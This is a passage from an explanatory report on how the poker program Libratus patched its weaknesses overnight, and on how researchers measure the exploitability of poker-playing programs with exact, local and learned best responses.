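Chou gave the best-known account, telling Spice and Allen around the midpoint, "It learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day." Les described a slower process to The Verge, saying the team found specific vulnerabilities in the early days and attacked them relentlessly, and after a few days these leaks "slowly started to disappear". He told New Equipment Digest, "We attacked them and attacked them, and now they're gone."

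The players had several theories about the cause. Some thought that Libratus played differently against each of them, and others thought that it adapted to their styles during play. The Verge reported that they believed the researchers were adjusting it by hand at night. Engadget calls the first two theories wrong, and Sandholm said after the match, in remarks quoted by The Verge, that an algorithm had done the patching. Libratus did change overnight, by adding bet sizes that the humans had used, so at least some of what Chou and Les noticed could have been real.

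Kim was more careful than either. He told Aupperlee that the team was "literally one step behind Libratus every day", and that each supposed hole had either been patched or had never been a hole, "just us being wrong the whole time". Nobody on the team has published a list of the weaknesses, the bet sizes they attacked or the chips they won from each, so an outsider cannot tell which holes were patched and which never existed. But the possible causes would lead to different results.

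Luck alone would produce much of what Chou described. The match's p-value implies that the result of a single hand varied by about 14 big blinds, so an average over 200 hands is typically off by about 1,000 mbb/g. If the players tried twenty new lines of play in a day, for 200 hands each, and every one would only break even in the long run, the best of them would still on average show a profit of about 1,800 mbb/g. The players would choose that line at night, use it the next day, and find that it had stopped working, although Libratus had not changed.

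Another possible cause is that Libratus randomly varied its bet sizes, so a note such as "it bluffs when it bets exactly two-thirds of the pot" would soon stop being useful. But it varied them mainly on the turn and river, so this cannot explain why a weakness in how it answered a preflop reraise disappeared.

Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus chose its overnight additions from the bet sizes its opponents had used in the first betting round. If it rounded a flop bet badly, it would therefore have kept doing so the next day, except in hands that began with a newly added preflop size. If a flop weakness seemed to disappear overnight, the players had probably misjudged it. Libratus also chose sizes by how often the humans used them and how far they were from the sizes it already had. It did not need to be losing to a size before adding it, so an addition does not prove that the players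 had found a profitable weakness.

### Bets of many sizes

The players described Libratus's mixture of bets more consistently than its weaknesses. After the first day, Les told The Verge that before the flop Libratus combined small bets, calls and very large wagers in a way that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person to balance. McAulay said it split its bets into three, four or five sizes. In a question-and-answer session quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim said it used perhaps 10 or 15 sizes, compared with one or two for most people. Sandholm and Brown say it could balance 10 sizes.

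These counts are impressions, and the random variation would have inflated any count of exact amounts on the turn and river. But the players were right that Libratus mixed its actions, and this made their search harder. If a situation came up 100 times in a day and Libratus always bet the same amount, the players had 100 examples of that bet, but if it divided the hands evenly among a check and five bet sizes, they had only about 17 of each.

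### The players' verdict

At the end of 2017, Les confirmed in *Brains Vs Ai Poker Challenge* that the team had hoped to find an edge in bet sizes missing from Libratus's list. He said they later discovered that the program learned each unfamiliar size overnight and "patched the vulnerability". He did not say how much they won before the repairs.

Les also said that Libratus played closer to equilibrium than any program before it, "so by definition it did not have weaknesses that could be exploited". But only an exact equilibrium has no exploitable weaknesses, and Libratus did not play one. His remark is also hard to reconcile with his statements in January that the team had found specific leaks and attacked them. The players' experience supports a narrower claim, that in twenty days they found no strategy that kept winning and could not tell how many of the leaks they attacked had been real.

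## How did Libratus patch its holes overnight?

According to its builders, Libratus changed from day to day because a component called the self-improver added a few of the preflop bet sizes that Libratus had been rounding each night, and computed a new strategy for each. This explanation was simpler than most of the players' theories.

### The nightly routine

In the account that Brown and Sandholm give, the self-improver repeated the same steps every day of the match:

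1. It collected the bet sizes that the four professionals, taken together, had used in the first betting round.
2. It ranked those sizes by how often the players had used them and how far each one was from the nearest size on the list.
3. It selected the top k sizes, with k = 3.
4. It computed a strategy for playing against each of them.
5. In the morning, it added each size whose strategy had come reasonably close to converging, meaning that more computing would change it little.

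If a strategy had not converged by morning, Libratus went on rounding that bet for at least another day.

The fourth step resembled the subgame solving that Libratus did during play from the turn onwards. A subgame that starts before the flop includes every possible flop, turn and river, so it is far too large to solve well while an opponent waits. Libratus also used the new strategy against nearby bet sizes, as Brown and Sandholm explain in their short paper on the system.

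Brown and Sandholm chose k = 3 because their computers could typically handle three bet sizes to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours, which suggests the work continued during the day. The machine counts are consistent with this. The self-improver used 196 machines, and the live solver used 50 per game. With four professionals playing two tables each, running both at once would take 596 machines, and Engadget reported that Libratus was running on about 600.

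The self-improver used about 3 million core hours in all. It can have added at most 57 bet sizes in the nineteen nights between playing days, so each took at least 50,000 core hours on average. An opening raise can be any of 19,801 amounts. At that rate, computing a separate strategy for every one would take about a billion core hours, some forty times what the whole project used. The builders therefore chose which sizes to compute based on the opponents' bets.

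The sources differ on whether the routine covered the flop. Brown told Pempus soon after the match that Libratus learned new preflop and flop sizes, but the later, peer-reviewed paper mentions only the first betting round. The paper's version is more plausible for a program that could add three sizes a night. An opening raise always comes up in the same situation, whereas the right answer to a flop bet depends on the three shared cards and the earlier betting.

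### An invented day of opening raises

The paper's main text names the two ranking criteria but gives no formula for combining them. The example below multiplies them, which is a guess, and uses invented numbers. Suppose Libratus's list of opening raises contains 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 big blinds, and the professionals open 3,000 hands in a day.

| Raise to (big blinds) | Times used | Distance from nearest listed size | Score |
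|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 600 | 0.25 | 150 |
| 3.5 | 170 | 0.5 | 85 |
| 2.4 | 700 | 0.1 | 70 |
| 2.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 2.9 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Libratus would spend the night working on the raises to 2.75, 3.5 and 2.4. The players' favourite raise, to 2.5, needs no work because it is already on the list. Libratus would also skip the raise to 5, which is the furthest from any listed size, because the players hardly use it.

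Some retellings mention only frequency, including *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. In this example, ranking the unlisted sizes by frequency alone would select 2.9 instead of 3.5. That would be a poor use of the night's computation, since treating 2.9 as 3 does little harm.

If the professionals bet the same way the next day, the raise to 2.25 would be only 0.15 from the new size of 2.4, and its score would fall from 50 to 30. The total score would fall from 425 to 100. A second night would deal with the remaining three sizes. Most of the benefit comes early, unless the players switch to new sizes, which restarts the process.

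### Solving with and without a second size

The self-improver could compute the new strategy in two ways. In one, the opponent could choose between the new bet size and a default size, which Brown and Sandholm call a sibling. In the other, the opponent had only the new size.

The difference matters because a player can choose different sizes for different hands. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a professional raises to 2.75 with 100 different hands, 20 of them strong. One raise in five then comes from a strong hand, and Libratus can call or reraise fairly freely. If the professional instead raises to 2.75 with only the 20 strong hands and 10 weak ones, and to 2.5 with the other 70, a raise to 2.75 means a strong hand two times in three. A strategy computed for a single raise size would still respond as if the chance were one in five, and would lose chips to the strong hands.

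When the solver includes a sibling size, the opponent can divide hands between the two sizes however suits them best. The resulting strategy is safer because it has to hold up against that division. Leaving out the sibling produces a strategy that fits a player who uses a single raise size for every hand. Brown and Sandholm concede that this version is riskier and could even be considered exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus left out the sibling only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

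That condition reduces the danger but does not remove it. A player who knew about the condition could raise to 2.75 with nearly everything until Libratus relied on the riskier strategy, then start raising some of the weak hands to another size. The professionals probably did not know the condition existed.

### Why the builders did not model their opponents

Programs that learn from their opponents usually look for mistakes, such as folding too often, and exploit them. Doing so would have made Libratus exploitable too, just as a player who always plays paper against someone who favors rock can be beaten with scissors. Brown and Sandholm note that one conservative family of techniques avoids this problem.

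Adjusting to opponents' play was riskier than usual in Pittsburgh because the four professionals worked as a team. If they had suspected that Libratus was adjusting to how often they folded, they could have folded too much on purpose one day and exploited the adjustment the next.

Adding a bet size does not create that opening. The self-improver used the professionals' play only to choose which sizes to study, and computed its responses by looking for an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore call the fixes universal, meaning they work against any opponent. A strategy added because Kim liked a certain raise would protect Libratus equally well against Chou, or against somebody who had never played the program. The term is accurate for the version with a sibling size, to the extent that the computation converged. It is less accurate for the other version, which Libratus used only against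 opponents with a particular habit.

Sandholm and Brown told Reddit readers that Libratus did not look at statistics of its opponents, but given the restriction, it must at least have counted their bet sizes. It did not look at their cards, even when a hand ended with the cards face up, and neither paper describes any estimate of how often the humans bluffed or folded.

### What counted as a hole

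In Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the result, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm said that an algorithm analysed the holes "the pros had identified and exploited" and patched the top three each night. He told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the algorithm found which holes were the biggest and the most frequently exploited. Most readers would take this to mean that Libratus worked out where it was losing chips.

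The published rule does not depend on wins or losses. In the example above, even if the professionals had been losing badly with the raise to 2.75 and making a large profit with the raise to 5, Libratus would still have repaired 2.75 on the first night and left 5 for later.

Sandholm's definition explains the gap. In a paper for a conference talk, he defines holes as bet sizes outside the program's abstraction. By that definition, a player "exploits" a hole just by betting a missing size, whether or not the bet makes money, and the "biggest" hole is presumably the size furthest from any size in the abstraction. Spice (2017) was more careful in the university's later article, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, writing that the module analysed bet sizes to detect "potential holes".

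An article in Communications of the ACM went further than Sandholm, reporting that Libratus constantly evaluated its strategies and changed the unproductive ones. The builders' papers do not describe this.

Ranking the holes by losses would also have worked badly. Over the 600 hands with a raise to 2.75, luck alone would typically shift the average result by about 570 mbb/g, so the program would mostly have been reacting to bad luck, as the professionals sometimes did. Bet counts don't have this noise, and the distance to the nearest listed size is exact.

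Some of the missing sizes were nevertheless real weaknesses. Brown told Pempus that the professionals noticed that Libratus responded poorly to particular opening raises. The builders had known about this weakness and expected it to matter little, but it turned out to be "a fairly substantial hole". Brown thought the players' plan to reraise nearly every hand was only a reaction to noise in their data, in which case there was nothing to patch.

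Libratus probably lost little by misreading the raise itself. Rounding 2.75 up to 3 makes it fold only a few hands that it should call with, and folding even the best of them loses only about 8 chips, assuming no further betting. If the hole was substantial, it must have come mainly from what followed, such as playing the flop with the wrong pot size or misjudging which hands the opponent would raise to that amount. Brown gave no figure for the loss.

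### Did the researchers change the program by hand?

Wired suggested that the researchers were altering the program by hand between sessions, and the players suspected the same. Les and Kim had reason to suspect this, since Claudico's builders had altered their program during the 2015 match.

In 2017 Brown told Pempus that nobody had instructed Libratus to fold more or reraise more often, and that learning the new bet sizes was "pretty much the only fine-tuning going on". He and Sandholm gave the same explanation throughout and published it in a peer-reviewed paper with pseudocode for the main components.

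Nobody outside the project has checked the nightly changes. Brown and Sandholm did not release the program's code, because people play this form of poker for money. But tuning by hand would have been an unpromising way to improve Libratus. Its strategy balances bluffs and strong hands across about 10^12 decision points, and a person who raised one bluffing frequency overnight would be as likely to create a weakness as to fix one. Automatic patching also explains the changes that the players most plausibly noticed, in Libratus's replies to particular preflop bet sizes.

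The builders chose the ranking rule, the number of bet sizes and the standard a strategy had to meet before Libratus could use it. They made the first two choices without reference to any particular hand.

### How much did the patches add?

Brown and Sandholm report no match between Libratus with the self-improver and Libratus without it. Their tests on smaller games and matches against Baby Tartanian8 measured the effect of solving during play, not of adding bet sizes overnight.

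Sandholm nevertheless told Eadicicco that Libratus needed the new algorithms in all three of its modules, and that any two of them "would not have done the trick". He cited no experiment for this. The claim may be true, but showing it would require a match without the patches.

The scores allow an indirect comparison, because the self-improver had added few bet sizes in the first days. After six days and about 28,000 hands, the humans were only 50,500 chips behind, or 18 mbb/g. Libratus won 186 mbb/g over the remaining 92,000 hands. Brown attributes the larger win rate to the overnight training, and the timing fits if the players found the weak opening sizes in the middle of the first week and the program then learned them.

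The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The two win rates differ by 168 mbb/g, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 187. The dividing line also falls at the humans' best moment. Moving it one day earlier gives 68 mbb/g before and 166 after, a gap of only about 100. The turnaround also came when the professionals decided to reraise nearly every hand, which would have lost them chips whether or not Libratus had changed.

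Libratus played without patches only on the first day, which it won by a little over 74,000 chips. If the players got through about 4,700 hands that day, their average over the first five days, Libratus won at roughly 160 mbb/g, close to its final margin of 147. One day's result has a margin of error of about 400 mbb/g, so the patches may still have been necessary, but nothing in it suggests that Libratus needed them to win.

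Others credit the solving Libratus did during play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes the win to Libratus being mostly a search-based program, one that computes its strategy as the hand unfolds. The matches against Baby Tartanian8 support this, since solving during play turned a narrow loss into a clear win.

The two components may also have depended on each other. Carnegie Mellon's announcement says the professionals responded to Libratus's strong late play by becoming more aggressive early in the hand. If so, the live solver pushed them towards the part of the game where Libratus still rounded bets and the self-improver was its only defence. A program with the solver but no patches might have won comfortably for a week and then lost ground as the players learned which raises it rounded badly, but no such match has been played.

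Later work suggests that the self-improver was a substitute for computing replies to unlisted early-round bets during play, which the builders could not yet do. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes a program called Modicum, which uses its blueprint only to estimate the value of positions. Whenever the opponent acts, including before the flop, Modicum solves a new game that starts just before that action, looking only a limited distance ahead to keep the computation small. DeepStack also computed its replies to unlisted bets in the early rounds, so neither program needed overnight computation to handle a new preflop bet size.

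### Was it fair to change the program between sessions?

The professionals were looking for errors in Libratus, but each night, while they slept, the program ran on a supercomputer and used their bets to decide what to repair. Finding an error could therefore help Libratus.

But the humans changed their strategy every night too, and Brown and Sandholm put no limit on how the players could adapt. The players could also learn from the cards Libratus showed, whereas Libratus ignored theirs. Claudico had also changed during its match, so Les and Kim could not have counted on a fixed opponent.

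Secrecy is a better ground for complaint. According to the university's announcement, Sandholm would share Libratus's secrets now that the competition was over, but during the match the players were still guessing at how it changed. If they had known the rule, a team that had found a profitable raise could have used it sparingly while making hundreds of raises to other unlisted sizes to fill the three places each night. Libratus would have needed a better selection rule to cope with that, and the match did not test the existing rule against players who understood it.

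Because of the nightly changes, Libratus's win rate of 147 mbb/g is an average over as many as twenty slightly different programs, each with a longer list of bet sizes than the one before. The program and its repairs together beat four professionals who were also adapting, but the result doesn't show how the same four would have done over 120,000 hands against the version they faced on the first day.

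## What do computed best responses find in poker programs?

The professionals had to infer each program's strategy from the hands they played, but anyone with access to the strategy itself can compute a counter-strategy directly. Researchers can do this exactly for limit hold'em and approximately for no-limit, and they have found weaknesses far larger than match scores suggest, even in programs that did well in competition. Nobody has published such a test of Claudico or Libratus, so these results are only indirect evidence about them, drawn from programs built in similar ways.

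### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

The calculation of a best response works backwards from the end of the hand. The program's action probabilities determine how likely it is to have reached a given river situation with each possible hand. These likelihoods give the average result of each action against it, and the calculation keeps the best one. That result becomes the value of the situation when the calculation moves back to the previous decision. At the start of the hand, the calculation has found both the best response and the amount it wins. The average of that amount over the two seats is the program's exploitability.

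Limit hold'em has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, counting both players' cards. Visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion states a second, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, point out. They made the calculation practical with four shortcuts:

- They stepped through the game as a spectator would see it, following only the bets and public cards, and evaluated all of the responder's possible hands together. The program's probabilities are the same whichever cards the responder holds, so the calculation looks them up once instead of up to 1,326 times. They estimate that this made it about 110 times faster.
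- They sorted the hands by strength at the end of each betting sequence. With five public cards there are 1,081 possible private hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. In a sorted list, each hand beats everything the previous hand beat and perhaps a few more, so one pass is enough. This was 7.7 times faster.
- They treated situations that differ only in their suits as one.
- They split the game into independent parts and ran them in parallel.

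With these shortcuts, they measured more than three dozen strategies in a total of about ten processor-years.

This does not make no-limit hold'em manageable. It has about 2 × 10^147 times as many decision points as limit hold'em, and even a shortcut that made the work a million times faster would only reduce that factor to about 2 × 10^141. A program like Libratus also has no complete strategy to look up, so the calculation would have to run the program's solver in every situation that could arise.

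### Polaris beat professionals despite a large leak

The University of Alberta's limit program Polaris, built for two matches against professionals, narrowly lost in 2007 and narrowly won in 2008. Bowling and colleagues list the exact exploitability of both versions alongside later Alberta programs. They also played each program against Cepheus, their near-perfect limit strategy, for two million hands in mirrored pairs.

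| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

A best response would have won 235 mbb/g from the version of Polaris that beat the professionals. Cepheus, which does not adapt to its opponent, won only 22 mbb/g from it.

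In a match with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, an edge of 235 mbb/g exceeds the 95% margin of error after about 1,700 hands, while an edge of 22 mbb/g takes nearly 200,000. If the professionals had known the best response in 2008, even a fairly short match would probably have shown a clear win. Their narrow loss suggests that they were far from playing it, but it doesn't show how much of the program's weakness they had found, because their own mistakes also affected the score.

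Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but it was almost twice as exploitable. Its builders had solved the simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed a much finer grouping of hands but gave no guarantee about the combined strategy. Unsafe solving failed in a similar way in the small games on which Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus's methods.

CFR-BR shows the opposite pattern. It used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011, but its builders looked for the strategy in that game with the lowest exploitability in real hold'em. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, but the two did about equally well against Cepheus. A program can therefore do well against a strong opponent while being highly exploitable, and making it much less exploitable may not improve its results.

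### How local best response works

Local best response, the algorithm that Lisý and Bowling used for no-limit, plays ordinary hands against the program and does not see its cards. However, the program must disclose how often it would take each action with every hand it could hold. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards it does not hold itself as equally likely for the program.
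2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program takes that action with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and here it gives exact probabilities.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if there were no more betting, by dealing every possible combination of the remaining public cards.
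4. It scores a call and each bet it may make. It assumes that the program will either fold at once or call, and that both players will then check to the end.
5. It takes the action with the highest score, or folds if no score is above zero.

Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the chance of winning. A call scores

wP − (1 − w)c.

For a bet of a chips on top of the call, let F be the probability that the program folds and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. The bet scores

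F × P + (1 − F) × [w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

In an invented example, the pot holds 1,000 chips on the river. Before the program acts, 40% of its possible hands are strong and 60% are weak. It checks with 30% of the strong hands and 80% of the weak ones. Strong hands that check are therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of all its hands, and weak hands that check are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so after a check its hand is strong 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 20% of the time.

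Suppose the algorithm holds a hand that beats half of the program's weak hands and none of its strong ones. The program never folds a strong hand, but it folds three-quarters of its weak hands to a bet of 1,000 and all of them to a bet of 3,000.

| Action | Program folds | Chance of winning if it does not fold | Score in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 40% | 400 |
| Bet 1,000 | 60% | 25% | 500 |
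| Bet 3,000 | 80% | 0% | 200 |

The algorithm bets 1,000. A professional could follow the same reasoning, but would have to estimate all the percentages from hands they had seen.

The algorithm's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The algorithm follows the rules and does not see the program's cards, so on average it cannot win more than the best response would.

The algorithm also needs much less computing than an exact calculation. A program that stores its strategy has to look up its probabilities for every possible hand after each bet the algorithm considers. A program that solves the end of the game during play already computes them for all its hands at once, so testing n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times the work of an ordinary match. Claudico's river solver and Libratus both worked that way, but Libratus needed so much hardware that testing dozens of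 bet sizes over many thousands of hands would have used a great deal of computing time.

Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response on a player who always calls. The best response to such a player is to wait for the last public card and bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50,000 mbb/g. Local best response won only 34,000 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was the favourite, even if later cards might change that. It won 49,000 when it had to wait until the turn to bet.

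### Four competition programs

Lisý and Bowling then tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Alberta's no-limit Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in 2016. The researchers did not test the 2016 winner, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8, because its builders could not support a test before the paper's deadline. They expected the program, which later served as a test opponent for Libratus, to be highly exploitable because its builders had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's storage limit.

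The table shows how much local best response won under different restrictions, in mbb/g. Each figure comes from 100,000 hands in mirrored pairs, with margins of error between about 50 and 160.

| What the algorithm could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Bet the pot or all-in, on turn and river | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
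| Bet only sizes on the program's own list, on turn and river | 4,743 | 4,789 | list unknown | list unknown |
| Bet any of 56 sizes, in all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Bet any of 56 sizes, on turn and river | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,180 mbb/g in at least one setting, with 97.5% confidence. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, less than a quarter as much.

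The opponent in the first row never bets or raises, so it cannot bluff or make anyone pay to see another card. It still won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g just by folding at the right times. By comparison, the professionals could use every option but had no access to the strategy, and they won 92 mbb/g from Claudico.

Betting earlier mostly reduced the algorithm's winnings. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 mbb/g with 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5,062 mbb/g when it could only check or call until the turn. A large early bet scores well because it often makes the program fold, but the fold ends the hand while the pot is small. Calling instead leads to bigger pots, in which the program's later mistakes cost more.

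### Which shortcut caused the losses?

The test can partly separate the weaknesses that come from grouping hands from those that come from considering only a fixed list of bet sizes. When the algorithm uses only sizes from the program's list, the program never has to round a bet. Hyperborean 2013 still lost 4,743 mbb/g under this restriction, or 94% of the 5,062 it lost when the algorithm could use other sizes. For the 2014 version, allowing other sizes did not increase the loss.

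Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to card grouping, because programs of this kind had usually come close to an equilibrium of their simplified games. The algorithm does not group cards, so it works with its exact hand and the exact hands the program could still have. It can therefore bet whenever most of the hands that would call are worse than its own.

The comparison may understate the damage from rounding. Claudico's ace-four and king-ten hands showed that a misread bet does most of its harm later in the hand, and an algorithm that looks only one action ahead does not choose bets to cause those later mistakes.

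The fifth program tested, "Full Cards", had the opposite weakness. It had a separate strategy for every hand but could bet only the pot or all-in. According to Moravčík and colleagues, computing it took almost two terabytes of memory and about 14 processor-years, even with stacks of only 100 big blinds, so its builders had little room for more bet sizes.

Full Cards was hard to exploit when its opponent used only the bet sizes on its own list. When the opponent could use the 56 sizes on the turn and river, Full Cards lost 2,403 mbb/g. An opponent limited to five sizes, some listed and some not, won 1,849 mbb/g. Those sizes were the smallest legal bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Both losses came when the program rounded each bet to one size. When it instead chose at random between neighbouring sizes, as Claudico did, it still lost 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g.

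Removing card grouping therefore did not produce a sound program, because the computation left room for only two bet sizes. In later work on DeepStack, the algorithm won 1,008 mbb/g against Full Cards in the same test when it used the 56 sizes on the flop and only folded or called afterwards. This is the closest published figure to a measure of Libratus's weakness on the flop, but it is a poor estimate, because Libratus had a much denser list of bet sizes and re-solved the game from the turn.

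Polk judged unexpected bet sizes to be Claudico's biggest weakness. Rounding bet sizes does create large leaks, but these results show that in the competition programs that group hands, as Claudico did in the later rounds, grouping led to larger losses against an opponent who knew the strategy. Grouping errors are spread across thousands of slightly misplayed hands, so a player who doesn't know the strategy is much less likely to notice them than to notice a fold with three-quarters of the stack already in the pot.

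### When the algorithm loses

The results for Full Cards also show how badly local best response can miss a leak. When both sides could bet only the pot or all-in, Lisý and Bowling could compute a full best response for that smaller game. It won 90 mbb/g against Full Cards, while local best response, with the same options, lost 536 mbb/g.

The algorithm fell 626 mbb/g short of what was possible. It assumes that betting will stop after its next action, which is roughly right against a program that plays passively. Against a sound program, it overestimates its weaker hands and calls or bets too often, then faces another bet. A positive score proves that the program has a weakness, but a negative score is uninformative because exploitability is never below zero.

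The size of a positive score doesn't reliably rank programs either. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 by no more than 20 mbb/g in their competition match. But local best response finds Act1 less exploitable, by about 1,300 mbb/g in the setting where Moravčík and colleagues compare them. Some of that difference may reflect how well the algorithm's simple assumptions suit each opponent.

### DeepStack

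Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response in four settings against DeepStack, which does not round its opponent's bets. The results appear here next to those for Slumbot.

| What the algorithm could do | Against Slumbot (mbb/g) | Against DeepStack (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | +522 | −428 ± 87 |
| Call until the turn, then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in | +4,020 | −383 ± 219 |
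| Call until the turn, then use 56 sizes there | +3,763 | −775 ± 255 |
| Call before the flop, use 56 sizes on the flop, then fold or call | +1,227 | −602 ± 214 |

The algorithm lost by more than 350 mbb/g in all four settings. The flop setting is the hardest test of DeepStack's new components, because there DeepStack relies most on neural networks to estimate what each hand will be worth later. The algorithm did no better when the researchers changed which bet sizes DeepStack considered for its own next action. It lost 479 mbb/g with fewer sizes and 406 with more.

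Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs or finding its weaknesses requires looking further ahead. The test rules out some leaks fairly well. Full Cards also beat the algorithm when the algorithm's bets needed no rounding, but lost heavily once the algorithm used unlisted sizes. DeepStack did not lose heavily to those sizes, which is good evidence that it had no comparable rounding leak.

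Beating local best response is much weaker evidence that DeepStack was close to equilibrium. A strategy exploitable for 90 mbb/g beat the algorithm by 536 mbb/g, so DeepStack could have won by 383 to 775 mbb/g and still been exploitable for about 90 mbb/g or much more. For the same reason, a win by Libratus over local best response could not have tested Brown's guess about how much a perfect player would win from the program.

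### Teaching a program to find the leak

The exploiter can instead learn by trial and error. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem, and the exploiter can look for the best strategy through repeated play. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, along with a search that tries out many possible continuations. Before trying each continuation, the search draws the opponent's hidden cards according to their exact probabilities, as local best response does. It then uses the network to estimate how the hand will turn out, so it can plan several actions ahead without assuming that betting stops.

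The paper compares the two methods on three crude hold'em strategies for which the true answer is known. It reports the sum of the losses from both seats, so the figures below are half the published ones, converted to mbb/g.

| Strategy | Exact best response | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always call | 1,165 | 805 | 1,155 |
| Random actions | 4,400 | 4,355 | 2,845 |

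The paper's text describes the game as no-limit hold'em, but the table's caption says limit. The numbers fit limit better, since always calling loses about 50,000 mbb/g in no-limit with 200-big-blind stacks. Either way, local best response did best against the player that always calls, because it assumes that its opponent will call to the end. Beating random play takes a plan several actions long, and the learned response won about 50% more than local best response against it.

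Learning to exploit an opponent takes a lot of computation, and when it fails, the reason may not be clear. In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute, while a learned one takes 150 seconds. Training for chess and Go used 68 specialised processors for a day.

In chess, the method learned to beat an early version of a program but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think this was because it won no games at the start and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it won easily by steering the game to positions where the opposing program ended play with a high estimated chance of winning, but the automatic scoring rules counted the position as a loss. Human players would have removed the stones that were already lost and awarded the opposing program the win.

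The trick was a real leak under the rules in use, but it is weak evidence of how well the program plays Go. A learned exploiter finds leaks that are profitable and easy for it to discover, and these may be neither the largest leaks nor the ones a strong human would look for. Timbers and colleagues did not try the method on a strong no-limit hold'em program.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use exact best responses in small games and learned or local ones in large games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding and bluffing game. It reports that learned exploiters won about 1.0 units a round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. Solly probably improved, but the exploiters would also have won less if the later versions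 had weaknesses that were merely harder for them to find.

In the small game of Leduc poker, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes the exact best response to each of its simple opponents and measures a learned exploiter's winnings as a fraction of the most that could be won. Against a player who acts at random, that maximum is 2.375 per hand, which agrees with the figure from Timbers and colleagues when averaged over the two seats.

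Another Leduc experiment shows that a strategy can have a large leak without making any large mistake. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) starts from an equilibrium strategy and shifts its probabilities slightly at every decision. The resulting opponents lose between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand to a best response, in a game with a one-chip ante, yet they have "no single blunder to find". A person reviewing the hands one by one would see only slightly odd frequencies. These leaks are more like the ones from card grouping than like Claudico's two bad folds, which were obvious as soon as someone looked at the pot.

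Local best response was still in use for full-size no-limit hold'em in September 2026. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a program that does not group cards or use a fixed list of bet sizes. It learns which amounts to bet through self-play, so it trains against many sizes and does not need to round them. Lisý had earlier devised local best response with Bowling, and Sandholm had led the work on Claudico and Libratus.

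After four days of training, the program won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g over 900,000 hands against an improved version of Slumbot, which amounts to a tie. Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g to the program, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. Its assumption that betting stops after the next action must be badly wrong against this program.

The score therefore does not show how exploitable the program is. The tie with Slumbot does not narrow it down, because the 2016 version of Slumbot was competitive even though it lost 4,020 mbb/g to the same algorithm. Kubíček and colleagues' learned exploiters had a similar problem in a much smaller game about dividing resources between contests. Some of their exploitability estimates were negative, which true exploitability cannot be.

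## How reliably can a professional find a leak by playing?

A player can notice an odd fold within minutes but needs many hands to learn whether exploiting it makes money. The result of a single no-limit hand typically varies by tens of big blinds, while most leaks are worth a fraction of a big blind. An algorithm with access to the program's strategy avoids much of this problem because it can calculate what a bet should earn without trying it.

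### How many hands does luck require?

The calculation starts from the standard deviation of one hand's result. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, measured it at about 26 big blinds over a million hands in which a simple program played against itself. DeepStack's games against professionals imply about 24. The figures below use 25.

If σ is the standard deviation and n the number of hands, the 95% margin of error on the average result is 1.96σ/√n. An edge of δ per hand equals that margin when

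n = (1.96σ/δ)².

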